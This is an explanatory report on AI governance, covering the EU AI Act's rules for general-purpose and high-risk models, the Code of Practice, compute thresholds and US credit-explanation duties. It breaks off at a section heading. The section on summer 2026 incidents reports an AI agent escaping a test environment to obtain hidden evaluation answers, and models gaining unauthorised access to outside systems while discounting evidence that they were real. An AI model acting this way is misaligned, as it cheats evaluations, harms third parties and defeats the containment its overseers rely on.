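# Government and international plans for AI, and the standards for transparency, safety and explainability

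## What plans, principles, standards and laws each do

Governments steer artificial intelligence (AI) through documents that range in force from spending plans and declarations of principle to statutes that a court can apply. By December 2026 the European Union, South Korea, Japan and several US states had passed statutes on AI. China had built a system of content tests, labels and registration, and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states, had opened a treaty for signature. The words "transparency", "safety" and "explainability" appear in nearly all of these texts, including non-binding ones, so their presence alone is a poor guide to what a company or an agency must do.

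The main distinction lawyers draw is between hard law, which is binding, and soft law, which is not. Soft law still matters because it can inform binding rules, as *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) explains to technical readers.

### Six kinds of instrument

An investment strategy is a government's plan for what it will fund, such as data centres, research grants or training for workers. A ministry or a head of government's office usually publishes it. It commits only the government, if anyone, and the government can drop it in a later budget. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey that sorts AI documents by formal legal status, puts strategies in a tier separate from both hard and soft law.

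A principle states an aim, such as "AI should be transparent", but does not specify any action, test or penalty. Governments issue principles individually or jointly, most influentially through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies.

A technical standard sets out practical details like which records to keep, which tests to run and who signs off. Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) write these standards, and companies follow them by choice unless a law gives them force. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) discusses one way to do that, incorporation by reference, in which a legislature names the standard in the law itself. The European Union uses a different method, in which its executive, the European Commission, requests a "harmonised standard" from the European standards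 bodies and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning they are presumed to have met the matching legal requirement.

A code of practice is a document that companies may sign to show how they meet a legal duty. Officials usually convene the drafting, and outside experts and the companies take part. Signing does not give a company the presumption of conformity, so a regulator can still find that it broke the law. Other voluntary codes are not backed by a statute or issued by an official body. The survey of middle powers excludes them unless following one gives a company a formal presumption that it has met a binding duty already in force.

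A statute is an act of a legislature and binds those it names. Most statutes leave the detail to an agency, whose regulations also carry the force of law. Agencies also publish guidance on how they interpret their own rules. This guidance is typically soft law, even when its wording is strict, and an agency can usually withdraw it far more easily than it can repeal a regulation.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. It affects companies through the national laws those states use to carry it out. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's treaty as the only binding international text on AI and classes the rest as soft law.

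Soft law, meaning documents with no legal force of their own, can still affect binding law. The EU's AI Act took its definition of an "AI system" from the OECD, so the OECD's wording now helps determine which products the Act covers. Soft law is also quicker to produce than binding law, and there is much more of it.

### Transparency for whom

Transparency means disclosure about an AI system, and the useful thing to ask is who receives it.

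Developers inform the public through published documents. For the most capable models, the main one is a safety framework, in which the developer explains which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk prompts it to act, and what it then does. Anyone can compare such a document with the company's conduct, but the company will leave out trade secrets and anything that might help an attacker.

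A regulator can receive full test results, incident reports and security details that the public cannot, but everyone else then has to trust the regulator to read the material and act on it.

A person affected by a system needs less but more specific information. She may need to know that she is talking to a machine, that a photograph is synthetic, or why a bank turned her down.

These disclosures serve different readers, so one cannot replace another. A person refused a loan cannot learn why from a model's safety report, and a regulator cannot judge a model's hacking ability from the label on an image. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting US risk guidance to Canada, similarly divides explanations into technical ones for reviewers, plain-language ones for affected individuals and summaries for oversight bodies. The guidance it adapts is *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework from the US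 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Disclosure makes a system's accuracy, security and fairness easier to check, but the framework cautions that a transparent system does not necessarily have these qualities.

### Two meanings of safety

The older meaning of safety comes from product law. NIST's definition, taken from an international standard, is that a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. This definition depends heavily on the defined conditions. The maker of a braking system or a diagnostic device knows what the product is for, can list the circumstances of use, and can test the product against that list.

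No such list exists for a general-purpose AI model, one that performs many tasks and that other firms build into many products. The newer meaning of safety developed around frontier models, the most capable of their time, and concerns severe risks to society. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give automated hacking as an example of a capability that can be used for good or harm. They also include among the risks the possibility that a model pursues objectives its developers did not intend.

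A system can be unsafe in one of these senses but not the other. A dosing system that miscalculates is unsafe as a product, but it threatens only its patients. A model that writes effective attack software on request may be working exactly as designed, and is dangerous because it can do so. Rules on product safety therefore tend to focus on testing a system for its intended use, while rules on frontier models focus on dangerous capabilities, whatever the intended use, and on plans to contain them.

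### Explainability and interpretability

Explainability is the degree to which people can get a true and usable explanation of why a system produced its output. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings, whether or not anyone receives an explanation.

People do not use "interpretability" and "explainability" consistently. In 10 of the 15 interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), participants tied interpretability to understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. NIST instead uses "explainability" for the mechanism, or "how" a system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for "why", or what the output means to the user. If a legal text uses either word without defining it, readers have to guess which meaning applies.

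*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) lists truth and usability as separate requirements for an explanation, under the names "explanation accuracy" and "meaningful". It points out that a system could satisfy the second with a clear explanation, suited to its audience, that has nothing to do with how the system reached its output. The two requirements also conflict, because a faithful account of a complicated process may be useless to a layperson, and an account short enough to help will leave things out.

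Some models avoid the difficulty because people can read them. The standard example is a small decision tree. Such a tree might refuse an applicant whose income is below a set figure and who has held their job for under a year, and the path through those two tests is the reason for the refusal.

A large modern model offers no such path. It consists of a huge number of numerical values called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them until the outputs fit the data better, and nobody writes a rule. To produce an answer, the computer turns the input into numbers, combines them with the parameters through layer after layer of arithmetic, and converts the result into a word or a score. Each output depends on a great many parameters, which also contribute to many unrelated outputs. An auditor could print every number in the calculation without finding a line that reads "income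 too low". Asking a chatbot for its reasons does not solve this, because its reply is produced by the same arithmetic and may not match how it reached the first answer.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that an explanation kept below a certain complexity must allow some error. A law that requires "full explainability" without specifying an acceptable error may therefore demand something mathematically impossible. The argument applies most strongly to attempts to explain everything a model does. Explaining a single refusal requires much less, and lawmakers can draft rules with that in mind.

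### Training compute as a legal threshold

Laws on frontier models usually identify the models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In an example from Heim and Koessler, one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. A thousand such chips at full speed would take about a year to reach 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

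One reason to regulate training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, is that a developer can estimate it before training begins, while a capability test needs a model to test. The figure is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing any trade secrets. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so regulating it keeps small firms out of scope. The main worry is what a model can do, and compute is related to that too. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts its data.

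Still, capabilities are an imperfect proxy for risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that compute is an even less direct one. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold, which is a reason to lower it. Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold roughly every 20 months, so a threshold that once covered a handful of models soon covers many. That is a reason to raise it if the newly covered models turn out to pose little risk.

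Which compute to count is also disputed. Developers improve a model after its main training run, and by the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, this work can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the operations spent on it. Heim and Koessler would have excluded them, partly because in 2024 they usually came to only about 1% of the main run. Overall, Heim and Koessler, like *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using compute as a first filter that triggers notification and testing, then choosing a model's safeguards based on the test results.

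### Five questions, and one refused loan

An enforceable requirement is a duty on a named party, with a way to tell whether the party met it, a body that checks, and a consequence for breach. Five questions bring out whether a rule amounts to that:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must they do?
3. How can anyone measure compliance?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?

The principle "AI should be explainable" answers none of these questions. Statutes can also leave them unanswered, most often the third. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) cites an analysis which concluded that the EU AI Act's provisions on explainability are too abstract to yield specific metrics easily.

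US credit law requires lenders to give reasons, under a rule that does not mention AI. The text is in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency.

The rule names the creditor as the responsible party because nobody can sue an AI system. The creditor made the decision and must answer for it, whether or not it built the model.

The act requires a creditor that refuses a completed application to notify the applicant in writing within 30 days of receiving it. The notice must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. A court can easily establish whether the creditor sent a letter, but under the act alone, a letter reading "you did not meet our standards" might be enough.

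The third question takes the most drafting. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Under the rule, a creditor cannot just cite "internal standards" or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually scored and must not leave out any principal factor. It suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, then reporting the largest shortfalls.

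Suppose applicants who barely pass average 40 points for income, 30 for length of residence and 20 for existing debts. An applicant who scores 38, 12 and 19 falls short of those averages by 2, 18 and 1. Length of residence is the principal reason for the rejection because it has the largest shortfall, and a court can check this by repeating the subtraction.

The duty is much narrower than the principle. The creditor may write only "length of residence" in the letter and need not explain how or why that factor counted against the applicant. The suggested method also assumes that each factor earns its own points. When a model's inputs interact, there are no separate points to subtract, so the lender has to estimate each factor's influence another way, and that estimate may be wrong. Colorado applies a different part of the same principle. From 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose their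 use of AI, show customers the data behind a refusal and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

The CFPB's *§ 1002.16 Enforcement, penalties and liabilities* covers the last two questions. Twelve named agencies each supervise particular kinds of creditor, and the Federal Trade Commission supervises the rest. Applicants can also sue, generally within five years. A creditor that loses owes actual damages and may owe punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case or, in a class action, up to the lesser of $500,000 and 1% of its net worth. An inadvertent error, such as a clerical mistake or a computer malfunction, is not a violation if the creditor corrects it promptly, but this exception does not cover a mistaken reading of the law.

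Massachusetts has applied this duty to a lender that used AI models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a July 2025 settlement with the student-loan company Earnest Operations, alleges that staff picked reasons for refusals from a drop-down menu that lacked some of the factors the models used, and chose another reason when the true one was missing. It also alleges that the company later used a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without any insight into the lending model. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million to settle these and several other claims, including discrimination. No court ruled on the claims, so the case shows that an investigator can check such a duty, but not how a judge would treat a lender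 whose model gives no readable reasons.

The CFPB's archived post *Innovation spotlight* states that the law does not permit creditors to use technology if they cannot give accurate reasons for their decisions, and points to a 2022 circular on complex algorithms. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the underlying regulation remained in force. The agency amended other parts of the regulation in 2026. The three changes that the law firm Greenberg Traurig listed in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) concerned discrimination claims, the discouraging of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. In August 2026 comments to members of Congress, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, still described the duty to give specific and accurate reasons as current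 law (NCLC, 2026).

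## The European Union's rules for the largest AI models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a short chapter on general-purpose AI models. Its rules bind the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever that company is based. National authorities oversee most AI systems, but the European Commission alone supervises these models, through its AI Office. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, kept that arrangement and widened the office's authority over products that a corporate group builds on its own models.

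The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on sale on that date have until August 2027 to comply.

### Documents that every provider owes

The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform. That range is hard to measure, so the Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rule of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

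Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) charts the documents that the provider of such a model must prepare for different readers. Officials can request technical documentation on matters such as the model's architecture, number of parameters and training, and the computing power and energy used in training. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter set of information about what it can and cannot do. The public gets a summary of the training content. Every provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and a provider from outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need not prepare the documentation for officials or for other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

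The training summary is the easiest part for outsiders to use. The Commission's template calls for the names of large public datasets and a list of internet domains that supplied the most scraped content (for a large company, the top 10% by volume). A newspaper can check whether its site is on that list. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, many developers had given only sketchy summaries, or none, by August 2026.

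Nothing in the chapter obliges a provider to explain an individual output. These documents describe only how a company made a model.

### Which models carry heavier duties

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk". Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal definition, which covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread at scale. This effect may come from a model's wide reach, or from harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

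That definition would be hard to apply on its own, so the AI Act presumes that a model meets it if training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, so this can happen before the model is finished.

The Act partly allows for the objection that compute is a poor proxy for risk, and its approach is fairly close to Heim and Koessler's advice to use compute only as a first filter. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold through secondary legislation.

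Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, as EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace-safety agency, notes. They include the model's size, its training data and compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its degree of autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

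This answers the objection, at least in the text of the law. If a developer trained a small model on the answers of a much larger one and got a capable hacking tool with 10²⁴ FLOP, the Commission could designate the model based on its benchmark results and autonomy, regardless of compute. But the developer would have had no duty to notify anyone, so officials would first have to find the model, probably after its release. The threshold, by contrast, catches large models early and automatically. Several of the designation criteria also measure inputs or popularity, which are not much better indicators of danger than compute is.

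The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, is meant to notice systemic risks. It can request information and send the office formal alerts about these risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*). In July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on such alerts during the year before its own enforcement powers began (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*). It did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, two months before that year ended, so there was no panel to send alerts for most of the year.

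### What the heavier duties are

Article 55 of the Act sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
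- They must adequately protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against attack and theft.

All four duties apply to a named party, and the Commission can punish a breach, but compliance is harder to measure. In the US credit example, a court could check the lender's reasons by repeating a subtraction, but no similar calculation can show whether a company's cybersecurity was "adequate" or its testing reflected the "state of the art".

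The Act leaves that detail to other documents. No harmonised standard exists yet for these models, so a provider cannot gain a presumption of conformity by following one. It can instead rely on an approved code of practice. If it does not, Article 55 requires it to show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

### The Code of Practice, step by step

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than a thousand participants commented. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers, and the third is only for the few with systemic-risk models.

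The transparency chapter provides a Model Documentation Form for meeting the documentation duty. A company fills in the model's release date, architecture and size, its licence and permitted uses, how the company obtained and filtered its data, and the compute and energy used in training. The form shows whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. The authorities receive their items only on request, and downstream companies should normally get theirs within 14 days of asking. The company that fills in the form keeps each version for ten years.

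Under the copyright chapter, companies promise not to bypass paywalls or ignore websites' machine-readable signals against scraping. They also promise to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright and to name a contact for complaints.

The safety and security chapter is by far the longest. It starts with the safety framework, which the company must finalize within four weeks of telling the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, and at least two weeks before releasing it. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of the framework.

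Next, the company identifies the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations, or of people who take high-stakes decisions

The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is.

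The company then compares the results with "risk tiers" it defined in advance. For the four compulsory risks, the tiers must be based on measurable capabilities, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do. The company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose it sets its next cyberattack tier at success in 50% of a set of simulated attacks, with a margin of ten percentage points. A model that succeeds in 42% would be below the tier but inside the margin, so the company would have to add safeguards or hold the model back until it could justify the risk as acceptable.

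The numbers in that example are invented. The main weakness of the scheme is that a real company would choose its own. A developer that sets a tier high enough will never reach it, and the Code has no common scale for comparing one company's tiers with another's. But the company does have to write down its tiers and its reasons for them before the results come in, and an official can read both.

Outside evaluation is the main check on the company's own tests. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. A company is exempt if it can show that the model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process. It is also exempt if it looked early for a suitable evaluator, for example through a public call, and could not find one. The value of this check therefore depends heavily on who counts as qualified and independent.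 The AI Office held a workshop on this question and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The company puts the results in a model report and sends it to the AI Office by the time of release. It generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. The public may see only a summary of the framework and the report, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. By contrast, the laws in California and New York make publication the main duty.

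After release the company watches for serious incidents. The Code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model played a part:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the escape or theft of the model itself | 5 days |
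| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until the matter is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Code adds the cybersecurity row. The Act's general definition of a serious incident lists the other harms but not security breaches, so a company outside the Code could more easily argue that it did not need to report a break-in.

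### Who signed and who did not

By early August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral, along with about twenty smaller companies. Some signed with reservations, including Google, whose president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that it created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. The large Chinese developers were not on the August 2025 list of signatories.

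A company that refuses to sign the Code is still bound by the Act. Meta must produce the same documents as OpenAI and, for any model above the threshold, carry out the same evaluations. It has to show that its own methods are adequate, whereas the Commission checks a signatory mainly against the Code. The Act also requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

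### The Commission's powers

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also runs a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, and another for firms building on a model to report its provider.

The Commission can take increasingly severe steps to enforce the rules. It usually begins with a request for information, which a company has a legal duty to answer. If the company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv. It can also demand access to a model and test it, or have independent experts do so. It can order a company to comply with a duty or reduce a risk and, as a last resort, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

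The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company can be fined if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives incomplete or misleading information, ignores an order or refuses access to a model. It can therefore be fined for how it handled an inquiry even if the inquiry finds no other violation.

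It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff for this. Agence Europe put the office's staff at 140 before the new powers began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. The July 2026 amending law calls on the Commission to give the office enough permanent technical staff, but only in its preamble. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism in Europe over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

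In November, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell raised a related problem in an open letter to EU leaders. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for instance on compute and test results. Their point applies to the Code's risk tiers, because an official who can only read a company's report can tell whether the company followed its own procedure but not whether its test results were right.

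### The incidents of summer 2026

The first serious test of these powers came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent running on two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. According to The Next Web, this one was trying to get the hidden answers to the evaluation it was taking. OpenAI called the breach unprecedented.

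Anthropic then reported that its models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By September it had disclosed four incidents of this kind. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to real systems. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

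JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reported that both companies informed EU officials. The incidents fit two of the four risks that the Code requires developers to address, cyberattack and loss of control, and they happened during the testing meant to detect those risks. A developer has to let a model attempt an attack to learn whether it can carry one out, so the test's containment is itself a safety measure.

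### Information requests and possible formal cases

The Commission used its new powers for the first time in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv that it had sent requests to some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them. The Commission asked how the companies stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, choosing those that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal approaches.

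By 9 October it had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and AI that improves itself. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which drew on a Euronews report.

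In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had since changed its risk assessment and security.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not announced a formal case or found a breach. Before fining either company, it would have to send its preliminary findings and hear the company's defence.

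### Does the research exemption cover a test that goes wrong?

Article 2 of the Act would be an obstacle to any such case, because it excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Both sets of incidents happened during tests of models not yet on the EU market, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

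Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks lawmakers never foresaw agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer has put into service. The Act's plain wording supports his reading, as does a general rule of EU law that an authority may impose a penalty only on a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

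A Commission official, speaking anonymously, replied that the Commission will not police testing as such, but that the Act is enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Officials compare this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Virkkunen has also said publicly that the existing rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026).

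The comparison does not fit the text very well. The exemption depends on when the activity takes place, and contains no exception for tests whose effects spread. Its exception for "testing in real world conditions" would not cover an agent that got loose on the internet by accident, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the rules.

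The providers' duties give the Commission a better argument. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* reproduces the requirement that providers assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its sale and use. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, a passage from the Act's preamble, calls for evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". These provisions would mean little if the Act covered nothing that happens before release. People familiar with the planned cases similarly suggested to Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

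Scannell's reading is compatible with part of this. The duties could apply only once a company sells the model, with officials then able to review how it assessed the risks beforehand. Under this reading, the Commission could fine a company for releasing a model after a careless risk assessment, but not for the escape itself. A model that never went on sale would fall outside the Act, however much damage it did, although other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply.

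This middle position seems the easiest to defend because it applies the words about development without removing the exemption. It also matches the Code, whose signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the scope of a statute, so the Commission would still need to link any breach to a model that the company went on to sell in the EU.

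Knowing when each model became available in the EU could also narrow the dispute, and may matter more than the comparison with a virus. The exemption ends when a model goes on the market, so it would be much harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale during the test. The Next Web described one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which seems at odds with the report that the incidents came before release.

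If the Commission imposes a fine, the company can challenge it in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The courts would then have to decide how far the exemption reaches.

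## Europe's high-risk rules and the standards they wait for

The AI Act's chapter on high-risk AI systems regulates what people use AI for, regardless of the underlying model's size. It covers a simple program that ranks job applicants but not a far more capable chatbot that writes birthday cards. Most of the chapter was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days earlier, postponed that to December 2027 at the earliest, largely because the technical standards companies were meant to follow did not exist yet.

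### Two routes into the high-risk category

An AI system can be high-risk in the first way under product safety law. It must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as a lift or a medical device, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), narrowed this route. According to its preamble, the old definition of a safety component risked covering too much. Software that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger counts as a safety component, but software that only saves electricity no longer does unless its failure could endanger someone. The Omnibus also took machinery almost entirely out of this route. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's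 machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The second route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A company can argue that its system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. A company that makes this argument must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but still requires companies to register.

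### The duties in Articles 9 to 15

Most of the work falls on the provider. Organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers, have a shorter list of duties, and some of them must explain individual decisions under Article 86. The provider's main technical duties are these:

| Article | What the provider must do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify, estimate and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | The remaining risk must be "acceptable" |
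| 10, data | Check training and test data for gaps, errors and bias | Data must be "sufficiently representative" |
| 11, documentation | Prepare a technical file before sale and keep it up to date | Little, because an annex lists the contents |
| 12, logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Which events are "relevant" |
| 13, information for users | Supply instructions on the system's purpose, performance and limits | The system must be "sufficiently transparent" |
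| 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Oversight must be "commensurate" with the risks |
| 15, accuracy and security | Make the system accurate, robust and hard to attack | Each must reach an "appropriate" level |

An inspector could check the technical file today by comparing it with the annex. Most of the other duties turn on an adjective.

### From "appropriate" accuracy to a test

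Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify the level or how to measure it. The provider must declare both in the instructions.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are qualified. A screening system selects 80 of the qualified applicants and wrongly selects 90 of the others. It has judged 890 people correctly, so its accuracy in the everyday sense is 89%. A system that rejected everybody would score 90%. A standard therefore has to begin by choosing a better measure, such as the share of qualified applicants selected, which is 80% for the first system and zero for the second.

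A standard that sets a pass mark also has to tell the auditor whether to apply it to the measured figure or to the bottom of its margin of error. With 100 qualified people in the test, a measured result of 80% has a margin of about 8 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, so the true figure could be as low as 72%. If the pass mark were 75%, the system would pass on the measured figure but fail on the bottom of the margin. With 400 qualified people and the same result, the margin would shrink to about 4 points and the system would pass either way.

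An average can also hide poor results for one group. If half of the 100 qualified applicants are women, and the system finds all 50 men but only 30 of the women, it finds 80% of applicants overall but only 60% of the women. The standard must settle which groups to test separately and how large a gap is tolerable. It also needs rules on when to repeat the test and where the test applicants come from, since a system tuned on Dutch engineers may do badly with Portuguese nurses.

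Engineers can answer some of these questions, but how many qualified women a system may wrongly reject is a question about fairness, so it matters who sits on the committee.

The European draft standard on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The standard can hardly set one pass mark for every kind of high-risk system, because a miss rate that is tolerable in a CV filter would be alarming in a tumour detector. It will more likely set out how providers should choose and justify a figure. An auditor could then check the reasoning and the arithmetic, but providers would keep some control over their pass mark, as signatories of the Code of Practice do over their risk tiers.

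### Who checks, and what a standard changes

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including hiring and credit, the provider does this itself, with no outside review required. It reviews its own technical file and quality management, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system.

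Regulated products follow the procedure in their own product law, which often involves a notified body (a testing organisation that a national authority has approved). Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards. Otherwise they need a notified body.

A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, so an authority that disagrees must show otherwise. Without a standard, a company must defend its own idea of "appropriate", and may learn only after years of sales that an authority disagrees. Fines for breaking these duties have the same ceiling as those for general-purpose models, with lower limits for smaller firms.

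A company can also lose access to a cheaper procedure when a standard is missing. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the amended Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or substitutes adopted by the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, it has to pay a notified body to do the check.

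The Act does not make the duties conditional on standards. A provider could have devised its own tests and complied on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers delayed the duties only because they decided that complying without standards would cost too much.

### Three years of drafting

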